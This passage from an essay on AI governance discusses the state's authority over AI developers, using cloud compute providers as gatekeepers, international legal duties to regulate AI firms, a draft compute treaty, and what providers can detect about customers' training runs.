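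The department had a serious argument as a buyer. The majority worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down in the middle of a military operation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the majority's judges, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at an earlier hearing. A customer who can't inspect a product and doesn't trust the seller can sensibly buy something else, and needs no authority over the seller to do so.

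An ordinary customer can't forbid other companies to deal with a seller, so the government was using its power as a sovereign to get better terms as a buyer. None of the arguments for authority supports this. Anthropic wasn't endangering the public by declining to help with autonomous weapons, which it said AI wasn't yet reliable enough to control. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

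Despite the dispute, the government keeps its authority over, for example, models that could help make pathogens, a capability it isn't trying to buy. But the dispute gives developers a reason to suspect safety orders from officials who also want their products. That suspicion is hard to dispel under Executive Order 14409, because the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, decides which models the testing framework covers. Developers would have more reason to obey a civilian regulator with no role in purchasing. Congress could also limit what the department can do to sellers. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes language in a July 2026 defense bill that would prohibit designating a domestic company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

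### Which firms, on which matters

| Basis of authority | What it gives the state | Firms it reaches | Matters it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raz's service conception | Power to bind | Developers under commercial pressure to overrule their own testers | Disclosure of test results; release decisions where the regulator would choose better |
| Duty to govern | Permission to set common rules | All firms the government can effectively regulate | Thresholds, deadlines and reporting formats |
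| Wellman's samaritan argument | Permission to coerce; a duty to obey if fair shares are added | Any firm whose cooperation is necessary to prevent a grave danger | Cheap precautions; expensive ones only if the danger is clear |
| Kant's assurance argument | Permission to coerce and power to bind | Developers that compete under the same government | Precautions that would cost a firm customers if it took them alone |
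| Consent, as Simmons requires | Power to bind | Firms that freely sign a code, contract or license | Whatever they agreed to |

Few theories of state authority would excuse the developer with 20,000 rented chips from publishing a safety plan. The plan costs little, the developer's rivals must publish one too, and the duty doesn't require the regulator to understand the model better than the developer does. Only a strict consent theorist would still object, mainly to the exact threshold.

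An order not to release the model needs much more support. Raz would require a regulator whose decisions are better than the developer's, and Wellman would require a serious danger that milder measures can't prevent. Kant's argument could justify a general rule that no one may release a model before it passes certain tests, but not an order against one developer that leaves its competitors free to sell models with the same abilities. Anthropic's claim that older models could reproduce the exploit behind the June order therefore matters to whether the order had authority, as well as whether it did any good.

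## May a state make one firm police another?

A developer has little reason to object to testing a model it built. A cloud provider hasn't built one and may not know what its customers do with the chips they rent, so a duty to check on them needs its own justification. The law sometimes holds people responsible for what others do with their help. By January 2013, 28 US states had made party hosts liable for damage and injuries caused by their drunken guests, as Alzola (2017) notes in *Beware of the Watchdog*, a critical study of such duties.

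A host, however, has poured the drinks and can see the guest swaying. How closely the provider of the 20,000 chips resembles the host depends on what it knows about the customer. It may know only the company name, the number of chips and the 150-day booking on the bill. Its staff may have reason to be suspicious, for instance because a customer that called itself an insurance company seems to be training a very large model. Or they may know that the customer hasn't published the safety plan that the law requires.

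### Four reasons for choosing the provider

A cloud provider contributes to what its customer does, because the customer can't train a model without chips. But the electricity company contributes too, and nobody expects it to ask for a safety plan. As with the shopkeeper asked for ammunition, blame depends mainly on what the contributor knows or ought to know. A provider is helping its customer break the law if it knows the safety plan is missing, but not if it has seen only the customer's bill.

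A provider might still have a duty to find out more about a customer. A car rental company has to look at a driver's license before handing over the keys, because cars are dangerous in the wrong hands and the check is easy. The comparison is persuasive for an order of 20,000 chips, which very few customers place, but weak for an order of eight. How much a provider contributed to the harm also limits how harshly the state may punish it for failing to check. The European Commission once recommended limiting auditors' liability to their own contribution to a loss. Similarly, a provider that carelessly skipped a check has done less wrong than the customer who deceived it.

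Another reason is that the provider may be the only one who can stop the run at little expense. Boatright (2007), in *Reluctant Guardians*, argues that cost-effectiveness should decide when accountants, lawyers and bankers act as gatekeepers. He imagines investors, who pay for gatekeeping and benefit from it, choosing the best way to protect their interests. A provider can look up a published plan in minutes, whereas a government agency would first have to discover that the run existed. If the customer turns out to be a shell company that ignores court orders, the provider can still switch off the chips.

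Cheapness is the only one of the four reasons that clearly supports routine checks on customers about whom the provider knows nothing, but it is also the easiest to abuse. Suppose a man's bedroom window has the best view of a drug dealer's yard. The police would save money by making him keep watch, but he could fairly object that they were using him as a tool, and that having a good view doesn't give him a duty to do police work. Boatright's investors can't make this objection because they pay for their own protection, whereas a cloud provider and its customers would be paying to protect the public.

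A company can't claim the dignity of an old man who is made to watch a dealer from his window, though its owners and staff can ask why the job fell to them. The best answer is that a cloud provider can police the developer with little effort and also contributes to what the developer does. Unlike the old man, whose window the dealer doesn't need, the provider supplies machines that the developer needs.

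The provider also profits. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the booking is worth

20,000 chips × 3,600 hours × $2 = $144 million.

The provider earns this rent whether or not the customer has a plan, so it profits from the breach in particular only if it learns of the breach and keeps collecting rent. Someone who unknowingly receives stolen money ought to return it, but has no duty to track down the thief. Profit is therefore a better reason to make the provider pay for checks than to make it carry them out.

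If checking a customer of this size costs $100,000, that is about 0.07% of the rent, and taxpayers have no obvious reason to cover it. Stopping the run is far more expensive, at $960,000 a day in rent alone. If an agency orders a stop and then finds that the customer had complied, both companies have lost money for the public's benefit. The state should compensate them, but it owes nothing to a customer that was breaking the law.

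The burden also varies between providers. A checking system that costs $5 million a year would take 0.01% of the revenue of a provider that earns $50 billion, and 10% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. The state could exempt small orders, or supply the software itself, so that the duty doesn't drive customers to the largest companies.

Finally, the provider may have the same duty as anyone else to help a stranger in serious danger when helping is easy. *Third Party Duty of Justice* (Hattori 2023) separates this humanitarian duty from duties of justice, which are typically enforceable. A person can believe that bystanders should help without wanting the state to punish those who don't. Valentini holds that duties to help the needy are always enforceable within a political community. Even if that is right, a duty to rescue begins only when somebody notices an emergency. A woman who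 sees a child drowning must help him, but she has no duty to patrol the lake in case a child falls in. Similarly, a provider with alarming evidence about a customer must report it, but one that has seen only a customer's bills doesn't yet know of anyone to rescue.

A lifeguard has to watch the water because he took the job. Hattori argues that accepting a role can give third parties duties to protect others. The argument concerns individuals and grave human rights violations, but it extends fairly naturally to a company that enters the cloud business knowing it will have to check its customers. A company that built its data centers before the state announced this duty has done much less to accept it.

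### Kraakman's conditions

Even a provider that ought to help may be a poor choice of enforcer. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman proposed a test for this in *Gatekeepers* (1986), which examines when the law should penalize private parties for failing to disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. He was mostly thinking of lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), who applies the test to the internet in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes its four conditions, which in plainer words are:

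1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
2. Private parties have too little incentive of their own to step in.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could take their business.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Penalties on developers haven't clearly failed. California's fines are too small to deter the largest developers, but the legislature could raise them, which would be simpler than enlisting a cloud provider such as Amazon. Kraakman's test supports using gatekeepers more strongly where higher fines wouldn't help. A shell company can disappear before anyone collects a fine, and even a large developer can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns. The case for checks by providers is therefore strongest for obscure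 customers and for the very worst harms.

It is easier to show that providers lack their own incentive to police customers. They already check whether customers can pay, because they lose money when bills go unpaid. But a customer without a safety plan mostly endangers other people, and a provider that asks for a plan may lose a $144 million booking to a competitor that doesn't. A legal duty that applies to all providers removes that risk.

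Reliability is where compute providers do worst. A customer that the three largest providers all turn away has few places to go within the country. But it may buy its own chips, rent abroad or divide the work. If the developer rents 10,000 chips from each of two providers for 150 days, each supplies about 5 × 10^25 operations, or half the Californian threshold. Neither has seen a run that needs a plan, although the total is just over 10^26. An agency that received both records could add them up, which is a reason to have providers report to the state even if they could be trusted to act alone. (How much they can tell about a customer's work from the outside is a technical question.)

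Whether rules can induce detection at reasonable cost depends on how lawmakers write them. Suppose a small laboratory's booking would earn a provider $50,000, there is one chance in 1,000 that the laboratory is a front, and the fine for serving a front is $100 million however careful the provider was. The expected fine is then

$100,000,000 × 1/1,000 = $100,000,

which is twice the profit, so the provider will refuse all 1,000 such laboratories to avoid one. Kraakman counted such costs to innocent third parties, and Zittrain cites a similar argument by Assaf Hamdani that strict liability for online gatekeepers would deter too much. Auditing offers some evidence of the same problem. Alzola quotes a member of the US audit oversight board who said that some small public companies were finding it harder to engage or keep one of the four biggest firms.

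If a rule punishes only providers that knew of a violation, providers can protect themselves by not looking. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) describes a proposal to make gatekeepers act on weaker evidence and report it to a designated regulator, which can call on more expertise. Under such a rule, a compute provider would have to run a short list of checks and report specified warning signs, and it would not be penalized if it did both and was still deceived.

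Kraakman also distinguished three roles, which Zittrain calls whistleblower, bouncer and chaperone. A whistleblower reports misconduct, and a bouncer refuses customers on simple grounds. A chaperone uses a long, close relationship with a client to monitor and influence what the client does. A cloud provider can report a 20,000-chip order or refuse one that comes without a plan. It can't easily chaperone a developer through safety tests, because it rents out machines and has no special knowledge of pathogens or hacking.

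### The regulator, the intermediary and the target

Kraakman's test concerns the incentives of gatekeepers and wrongdoers. The model that Abbott and Levi-Faur developed with Duncan Snidal adds the regulator and looks at how all three influence one another. It runs from the regulator (R) through an intermediary (I) to the target (T):

R → I → T

In the running example, the agency is R, the cloud provider is I and the developer is T. Regulators use intermediaries for something they lack themselves, which may be the ability to do work in the field, expertise, independence, or legitimacy in the eyes of the people involved. A cloud provider plainly has the ability to work in the field, since it controls the machines and meters their use. Its expertise covers chips and networks but only part of AI safety. Its independence from developers varies widely, and its legitimacy depends on whether customers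 think it treats them fairly.

Providers can also influence the agency, and developers can influence providers. Providers could usefully tell the agency that developers are training dangerous models below the threshold. They could also press for rules that suit themselves, much as inspection firms prefer checking documents to visiting sites because it costs less. A developer may influence its provider, especially since it is a paying customer and can threaten to take its business elsewhere. Abbott and Levi-Faur treat this as a form of regulatory capture, in which the target dominates the body meant to watch it.

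An agency that dominates the provider causes a different problem, because customers stop trusting the provider. Customers give the provider valuable secrets and might feel betrayed if it began to report on them. Heim and colleagues accept that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, including to foreign governments. Customers who distrust their provider also have more reason to disguise what they are doing.

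The complaint is strong if the provider reads a customer's code, but much weaker if it reports only the customer's name and the total computing it used. A lawyer's client has to speak freely to get good advice, so a lawyer who reports what clients say damages the service. But a cloud customer can still train a model when the state knows how many chips it has rented. Providers can also warn customers in advance. Van Loo finds that firms in this position have to include in their contracts a right to inspect the other party. The warning makes the report less of a betrayal, though the customer has little choice if every provider must include the same clause.

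### Cordelli's objection

In *The Privatized State* (2020), the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli applies Kant's objection to private rule to governments that hand public functions to private organizations. She argues that when a company decides what other people are entitled to, it subjects them to a private will, even if it decides well. Volokh (2026), in the critical review *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, sets out Cordelli's three conditions for the legitimate use of delegated power. First, the people must have validly authorized it, which they can't do if they give away so much that they lose control of their own government. Second, whoever uses the power must act in the people's name, for public reasons. Third, the decisions must stay within the mandate as the public understands it.

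Cordelli argues that private organizations tend to fail all three, and gives the example of WorkOpts, a company that ran welfare services for US states. Its contracts required it to serve 1,200 people a year and find jobs for at least 10% of them. Its parent company wanted an 8% profit, and caseworkers ended up with far less time for each person. In Cordelli's view, WorkOpts met its contractual targets but wasn't acting in the government's name, because it interpreted its duties with profit in mind.

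A cloud provider has a worse conflict of interest than WorkOpts, since it earns its money from the customers it would be checking. It may be too lenient with a large customer and, if it fears a heavy fine, too harsh with a small one. Cordelli also warns that officials who stop doing a job lose the ability to supervise it. If a government left all compute checks to three companies, it might soon have no staff who could judge the quality of those checks.

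But Cordelli's objection is to private actors who decide people's rights and duties. Icardi (2024), in a review also called *The Privatized State*, stresses that Cordelli means something close to legislative power, as opposed to merely carrying out a task. Cordelli's example is a private health organization with money for only one of two patients, each with a reasonable claim to treatment. By choosing between them, it decides what each is entitled to. A provider makes no such decision when it records 20,000 chips, 150 days and a customer's name, or when it only checks whether a required plan exists. A provider that judges whether the plan is "adequate" is much closer to the health organization.

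This distinction between keeping records and judging is the best reply to Cordelli, but it depends on how the state uses the records. If the state automatically freezes any customer that a provider marks as suspicious, the provider has in effect judged the customer. The agency has to make its own decision, and the customer needs a chance to answer. In some emergencies, such as when a model is attacking other computers, the provider must act first. It could then suspend the run for a day or so while a public official decides whether to continue the suspension.

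Volokh, who favors judging privatization by its results, rejects more of Cordelli's argument. He replies that governments can attach public-law duties to private work by contract or statute, so a provider could be required to give reasons, treat like customers alike and accept appeals. He adds that real democracies fall well short of Cordelli's ideal, so the choice is between imperfect public decisions and imperfect private ones. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, a review more sympathetic to Cordelli, also argues that policymaking by public officials faces similar challenges to its legitimacy.

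Part of Volokh's case depends on a contractor's freedom to refuse the work. WorkOpts could have refused, but a cloud provider with a statutory duty can do so only by leaving the business. Volokh allows that regulating a fully private industry may take away some freedom. His point about statutes still holds, and it gives the state a reason to place the duty to decide on itself, since a public agency already has to give reasons and face appeals. Cordelli accepts that a few instances of privatization may do no harm until they add up to a loss of self-government, and a duty to keep billing records for the largest orders falls far short of that.

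### When the provider is the developer, or owns part of it

Heim and colleagues noted in early 2024 that the most advanced AI research was taking place at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them. Their examples included Microsoft's collaboration with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's links with Anthropic. Competition authorities in the United States and Britain had already begun inquiring into these relationships.

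An investment can matter much more to a provider than the rent. Suppose it owns 20% of a developer worth $300 billion, and reporting a violation would reduce the developer's value by 5%. The provider's stake would lose $3 billion, about 20 times what it earns from the 20,000 chips. A fine of a few million dollars for failing to report would hardly affect its decision. (The figures are invented, but a stake doesn't have to be very large to outweigh the rent.)

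Partners don't always protect each other. A report by Amazon researchers was among the evidence behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic. But Amazon also makes models, and a provider that competes with its customer can gain from reporting too much or too little. It could also use what it learns about the customer's training runs. An agency should therefore be wary both when a provider accuses a customer and when it reports nothing.

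A provider's conflict of interest does the least damage when the provider has little discretion. If the law requires it to send the agency the metered total for every customer above a threshold, it would have to falsify a record to leave out a partner, which is riskier and easier to prove than judging the partner generously. If the law requires it to report "concerning" customers, it can always say that it wasn't concerned. Close partners would be the best at monitoring a developer because they know its work, but the state also has the most reason not to rely on them.

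When one company both owns the chips and trains the model, there is no intermediary. Applying the same rules to its internal use, as Heim and colleagues propose, doesn't give the state a second source of information. The state would need its own inspectors or an outside auditor. If the company chose and paid the auditor, it could pick a lenient one, so the agency should choose the auditor and recover the cost from the company.

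## Do states owe it to one another to regulate AI firms, even when rivals do not?

A law can assure a developer that competitors in the same jurisdiction must take the same precautions, but California can't control what China requires of companies in Shanghai. In May 2026, President Trump cited the US lead over China as a reason for not signing an order on AI testing. But under international law, a state owes other countries a reasonable effort to control dangerous private activities on its territory, and a rival's failure to do the same doesn't usually end that duty.

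### Answering for private companies

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington. Arbitrators held Canada responsible, on the principle that no state may let its territory be used in a way that seriously injures another. In 1949 the International Court of Justice found Albania responsible after mines in its waters killed more than 40 British sailors. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the court concluded that Albania must have known about them and had given no warning.

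The standard in such cases is due diligence, so a state that makes a serious effort isn't in breach merely because the effort fails. The ICJ explained it in July 2025, in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) on climate change. A state must do more when the harm is more likely or more serious, and when its own capabilities are greater. Suitable measures can include legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, with enough vigilance to make them work. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, reads the court as requiring states to do their utmost.

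Some participants in the case argued that states can't be responsible for greenhouse gases that private companies emit. The court replied that a state answers for its own failure to regulate those companies. This is a second-order duty, although the court didn't use the term. *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) observes that the court was otherwise restrained about the private sector.

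Suppose the developer with 20,000 rented chips trains a model that criminals use to attack hospitals abroad. Its government has probably done enough if it had a testing law and competent inspectors, and the developer forged its results. A government that had never asked any developer about hacking would struggle to show diligence. It could be in breach before any attack, because the court held that responsibility doesn't depend on damage. Compensation does depend on damage, and also requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link. That link might be easier to prove against one developer's government than against one of the many countries that contributed to a flood.

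The opinion isn't binding, though the law firm Slaughter and May expects it to be influential, partly because all fifteen judges adopted it. A bigger difficulty is that it concerns the environment, and a cyberattack on a hospital isn't environmental damage. The Albanian case supports a wider duty, but only for a state that "knowingly" lets others use its territory to violate another state's rights. A government that has never examined a model might plead ignorance, but that becomes less believable once developers publish reports on what their models can do.

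The court also held that states owe their climate duties to the whole international community, since all states share the atmosphere. Any state can therefore demand compliance, even if it has suffered no special injury. Nobody has established that states owe duties over AI to the whole community in this way. A country that suffers an attack could complain on its own behalf, but merely disapproving of American AI policy probably wouldn't entitle it to complain.

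### The rubbish tip in Istanbul

Human rights law protects people directly. In 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip beside a slum in Istanbul and killed 39 people. An expert report had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life. It held that states must regulate dangerous activities, public or private, and that the rules must cover "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" and require "all those concerned" to take practical measures to protect people.

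These last words suggest that a state's duty may extend to companies that supply or service a dangerous activity, which could include cloud providers, as well as the company that runs it. But the court left states a wide choice of means, so a government could meet the duty by supervising developers itself.

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) address companies more directly. They give states a duty to protect people's rights and companies a responsibility to respect them. A company should avoid contributing to abuses and try to prevent those linked to its operations through its business relationships. A compute provider that followed the principles would use its influence to try to stop a customer from endangering people. But a provider that did nothing would not break international law, because the principles don't bind companies. To make them binding,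 a state has to turn them into law.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. China hasn't signed it. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU isn't a member, so three members and one other party still have to ratify.

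The convention treats private companies more leniently than public bodies. Parties must apply its obligations to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party may either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the full obligations, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU declared that it would rely on its AI Act.

Even if the convention takes effect, it will barely apply to the 20,000-chip training run, because it largely exempts research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use. It also doesn't apply to national defense.

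### From precaution to a duty to regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They begin with the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle now extends beyond the environment, since courts and treaties have applied it to public health and food safety.

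The argument for precaution also draws on the right to life. In 2019 the United Nations Human Rights Committee said that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if those threats never result in a death. The European Court of Human Rights has also required states to regulate hospitals without waiting for a specific danger to a patient. If states must act on uncertain threats to life, and AI is such a threat, they must assess the danger and create rules that deter it.

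Extinction risk is the hardest case for this argument, because experts disagree about whether the threat exists. The Istanbul authorities, by contrast, had a report about methane at a particular site. The European Court requires a "real and immediate" risk before it finds that police should have protected a particular person. Druzin and colleagues reasonably reply that this test suits a threat to one witness better than a danger to everyone.

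One of their examples, *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), is weaker than it looks. Torres Strait islanders complained that rising seas could make their islands uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. The Human Rights Committee was willing to consider a threat that far off, but it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government could also argue that it still has time to act on AI, unless its own advisers expected dangerous models within a year.

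The argument, like Shue's rule for acting without reliable probabilities, works better for familiar dangers such as cyberattacks. After Mythos, governments had specific reasons to examine the next such model, whether or not AI could end humanity.

The legal status of precaution is also disputed. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as a general principle of law. In 2011, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend toward making it customary law. In its climate opinion, the ICJ treated it as a guide to what due diligence requires, which is less than an independent duty. Druzin and colleagues would like precaution to require developers to prove their models safe before release, but they admit that this reading lacks sufficient international support. The ICJ declined to reverse the burden of proof in a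 2010 case about pulp mills.

States probably have a duty to regulate even without a general precautionary principle, because due diligence already takes account of uncertain harms. How much they must do depends on the burden of regulation as well as the danger. Critics such as the law professor John McGinnis think regulation would sacrifice sure benefits to prevent speculative harm. The Rio Declaration gives this objection some support because it requires only "cost-effective" measures. The objection is weak against a requirement to test models for hacking ability, but it could be decisive against a ban on large models.

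The duty does not prescribe specific measures, so the United States could argue that its combination of state laws, export controls and voluntary testing is enough. That argument is hard to assess because the federal testing framework is secret. A court would probably want evidence that somebody checks the most capable models and can stop a dangerous release, but these cases do not require a license for every model or know-your-customer checks by every cloud company.

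It is unclear whether anyone could bring such a case. The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including Britain and France, but most frontier developers are in the United States and China. Within Europe, the duty mostly protects people under a state's own jurisdiction. In 2024, for example, the European Court rejected claims that six young Portuguese had brought against 32 other countries over climate change. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights takes a broader view of harm across borders, as Druzin and colleagues point out, but the United States doesn't accept its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction.

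### If other countries let their firms race

Supporters of the race can accept all of this and still say that one country's restraint is useless, or worse, if others don't join in. Whether they are right depends on how the risks combine. Suppose each of two countries has one developer, and the chance that a developer causes a catastrophe in a given year is 2% if it is careless and 0.5% if it is careful. For chances this small, simple addition is accurate enough:

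- Both careless: 2% + 2% = 4%
- One careful: 0.5% + 2% = 2.5%
- Both careful: 0.5% + 0.5% = 1%

A country that makes its developer careful removes 1.5 percentage points whatever its rival does. It loses that benefit only if its rules make the rival more dangerous, perhaps by driving customers and engineers abroad. If they raised the rival's risk from 2% to 3%, the total would still fall from 4% to 3.5%. If they raised it to 4%, the total would be 4.5% and the rules would have backfired. (The figures are invented.)

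The objection is stronger if the first company to reach some capability gains a lasting advantage. A three-month delay could then let a careless rival overtake a developer with a two-month lead, but it would matter much less to a developer that was a year ahead. The objection applies to rules that cause long delays, not to requirements for safety plans or incident reports, which hardly slow a developer down.

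The law gives rivals' conduct even less weight. The ICJ held that a state can be responsible for damage even if claims aren't brought against every other state that contributed to it. As a countermeasure, an injured state may suspend some of its duties toward the state that wronged it, but not its duties to protect fundamental human rights. Americans therefore keep their claim to protection against an American developer even if China has failed to control a Chinese one.

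### Caney's six responses

When others don't do their part, there is more to consider than whether to carry on or give up. Caney lists six possible responses to non-compliance on climate change, and each has a counterpart in AI:

| Response | On climate change | On AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the target | Accept more warming | Accept more risk, and prepare for dangerous models to spread |
| Take on others' share | Cut one's own emissions further | Pay for software repairs, vaccines and safety research that protect other countries too |
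| Burden innocent third parties | Build a dam that displaces villagers | Deny chips to harmless foreign users |
| Let victims burden those who don't comply | Take steps against heavy emitters that would otherwise be wrong | Restrict trade with countries that tolerate reckless developers |
| Compromise other ideals | Flood a place of great natural value | Keep research secret that scientists would normally publish |
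| Change the incentives | Subsidize clean technology | Offer chips and market access to developers that pass safety tests |

When other states don't comply, a state is excused only from precautions that have no value unless others take them too. Suppose a government delays the release of a model by a month so that hospitals can repair their software. If a foreign company releases an equally capable model the next day, attackers can use that one, and there is little reason to continue the delay. The government should still test its own developer's next model, because a test can reveal a danger that the foreign model doesn't have.

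Other countries' failures can also add duties, but less directly than in Caney's case. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so one country can make up for another's emissions by cutting more of its own. AI risks can't be offset this way, because more testing in California doesn't make a careless developer's model in another country safe. But a careful state can reduce the damage such a model might cause, for example by helping hospitals abroad defend their computers.

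Caney thinks only some agents must take on extra work, depending on whether they already have more or less than their fair share and on what they can change. He expects more of Germany than of Bangladesh. On this view, the United States must do more about AI than a country with no frontier developers and few chips. The rivalry objection is also weakest for the United States, because its influence over chips and cloud services gives it ways to change its rivals' behavior.

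A state with that influence should usually begin by changing incentives. Caney's examples include a fund, proposed by the philosopher Thomas Pogge, that would reward companies for developing and sharing clean technology. A similar fund could pay developers for safety methods according to how many competitors adopted them. That would make safety measures cheaper for a rival without requiring its government to trust anyone. The fund would do little about a developer that ignored safety even when the methods were free.

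Imposing burdens needs a stronger justification. Caney's fourth response is for victims, and almost any country could be a victim of a reckless developer. But a state that punishes another for lax rules should have comparable rules at home. Otherwise it is only protecting its own companies. The target must also have fallen short of some standard. The November 2026 export rule doesn't meet this condition because it covers Chinese-headquartered customers no matter how carefully they train their models. Its defenders have to rely on national security instead.

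Burdens on innocent third parties are the hardest to justify. Caney includes them because a policy with harmful side effects may still be better than doing nothing, but he insists on counting how it affects health, poverty and other interests as well as the original problem. If a shortage of chips stops a Malaysian laboratory from developing a drug, that loss counts against the policy even if no official intended it. Secrecy also does harm, because outside scientists can't find mistakes in research they haven't seen.

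### Reaching foreign firms through chips and clouds

A state can't send inspectors into another country's data centers without permission, but it can generally attach conditions to what leaves its own territory. The US uses this power in its export rule to influence who rents American-designed chips in Malaysia. Trade agreements restrict export bans but contain a broad exception for security. Refusing to sell a chip is the easiest measure to defend. Requiring the Malaysian operator to report on its tenants is harder because it gives one government influence over people who live under another.

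Under international law, Malaysia has the main responsibility for what happens in Malaysian data centers because they are on its territory. The United States has the same kind of responsibility for data centers in Virginia, including those that serve foreign customers. If a foreign company rents chips there to train a model for cyberattacks, the United States has a duty to take reasonable precautions and the power to switch the chips off. Yet the export rule applies abroad and not to data centers in the United States, where the American duty is strongest.

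The United States would have a better case for imposing conditions on overseas data centers if American ones had to meet them too. A rule that any customer renting 20,000 chips must have a published safety plan would apply equally to developers from Texas and Beijing. For data centers in Malaysia, the rule would also need to give the Malaysian government a way to object. The United Nations text of the climate opinion includes duties to cooperate, and to notify and consult other states about significant risks. Those duties concern the environment, but a government that wants help policing Malaysian data centers also has practical reasons to consult Malaysia.

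### A draft treaty on computing

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition of states led by the United States and China. Each state would be responsible for monitoring the computing on its territory. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction.

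Members would have to ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Developers could do runs between 10^22 and 10^24 if they declared them and accepted monitoring. Each government would have to locate every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it into a facility that an international technical body could monitor. Members would also track the production of new chips and ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the limits harder to verify. They could take protective action against a country that seemed to be building superintelligence, even if it hadn't joined.

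The limits are far stricter than any law in force. The cap is a tenth of the threshold for the EU's strictest tier and a hundredth of California's threshold, and both jurisdictions allow training above those thresholds. At the rate assumed earlier, 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, the 20,000 rented chips would reach the cap in about 35 hours. A cluster of 16 chips would reach the declaration threshold in 18 days but would take almost five years to reach the cap.

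The treaty would answer the rivalry objection better than a promise, because each government could check what the other's developers were doing. But the ban on large training runs goes well beyond what due diligence or the right to life has so far required of states. Governments that reject the ban could still adopt the monitoring and exchange records of who was using large clusters. No government has adopted the ban or the monitoring, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

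They also accept that better training methods could weaken the limits. If developers learned to do with 10^23 operations what now takes 10^25, the cap would no longer stop them, and members would have to lower the threshold and monitor more machines. Sixteen H100s already fit into two standard servers, so inspectors would have to find them mainly through sales records.

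## Can compute providers see enough to do the job?

A government can't fairly punish a compute provider for missing something the provider had no way to see. Providers know who pays them and how much computing each customer uses. With some effort, they can usually tell whether a customer is training a model, but not whether the model is dangerous or whether its developer has tested it. The case for making providers help secure compliance therefore depends on how much a regulator can do with records of who used computing, when, and how much.

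### Four roles and the data they need

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers, and in 2024 they judged how feasible each one was:

| Role | What the provider does | What it needs | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protects models and data from theft | Guards, access controls, firewalls | Good against opportunists, poor against expert state-backed hackers |
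| Record keeping | Stores information about customers and their use of the machines | Names, payment details, bills | High, since providers already do it |
| Verifying | Checks who the customer is, what kind of work it runs and how much compute it uses | Identity documents, bills, readings from chips and networks | Likely for large customers, but not for details of code or data |
| Enforcing | Limits or cuts off access | Control over accounts and machines | High for a whole account, not yet possible for one particular model |

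A state could reasonably require providers to guard their buildings and update their software, but it would be unreasonable to fine every provider that a foreign intelligence service breaks into. A provider can enforce rules by switching off all 20,000 chips in the running example, but it can't pick out one dangerous model among several without looking at the customer's files.

### Checking who the customer is

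Providers already collect customers' names, billing addresses, bank details and login IP addresses. Customers can falsify much of this, but they can't easily falsify how many chips they rent or for how long, because the provider measures both itself.

Few customers can rent enough chips to train a frontier model, so a provider can investigate each of them thoroughly. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing banking's "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns the customer. If a company registered last month wants to spend $144 million on chips, the provider should find out where the money comes from.

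Reliable identities also make the other records more useful, because an agency can add one provider's figures to another's only if it knows that both concern the same customer. The November 2026 export rule already gives some providers a reason to look into ownership, though only to find links to China and other embargoed countries.

### Telling training from other work

AI chips can train models, run them, render films or carry out scientific simulations. A large training run stands out from these other uses because it uses thousands of chips together, keeps them busy at a fairly constant rate, moves data between them in regular patterns and exchanges little data with the internet. A provider can observe this without opening the customer's files. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that they often already collect this kind of data to make their services run better.

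Energy use is another clue to whether a customer is training a model or running one. Training on a passage of text uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it. This is because training adds a second step, which calculates how to adjust the model's internal numbers and takes about twice as much computing as processing the text.

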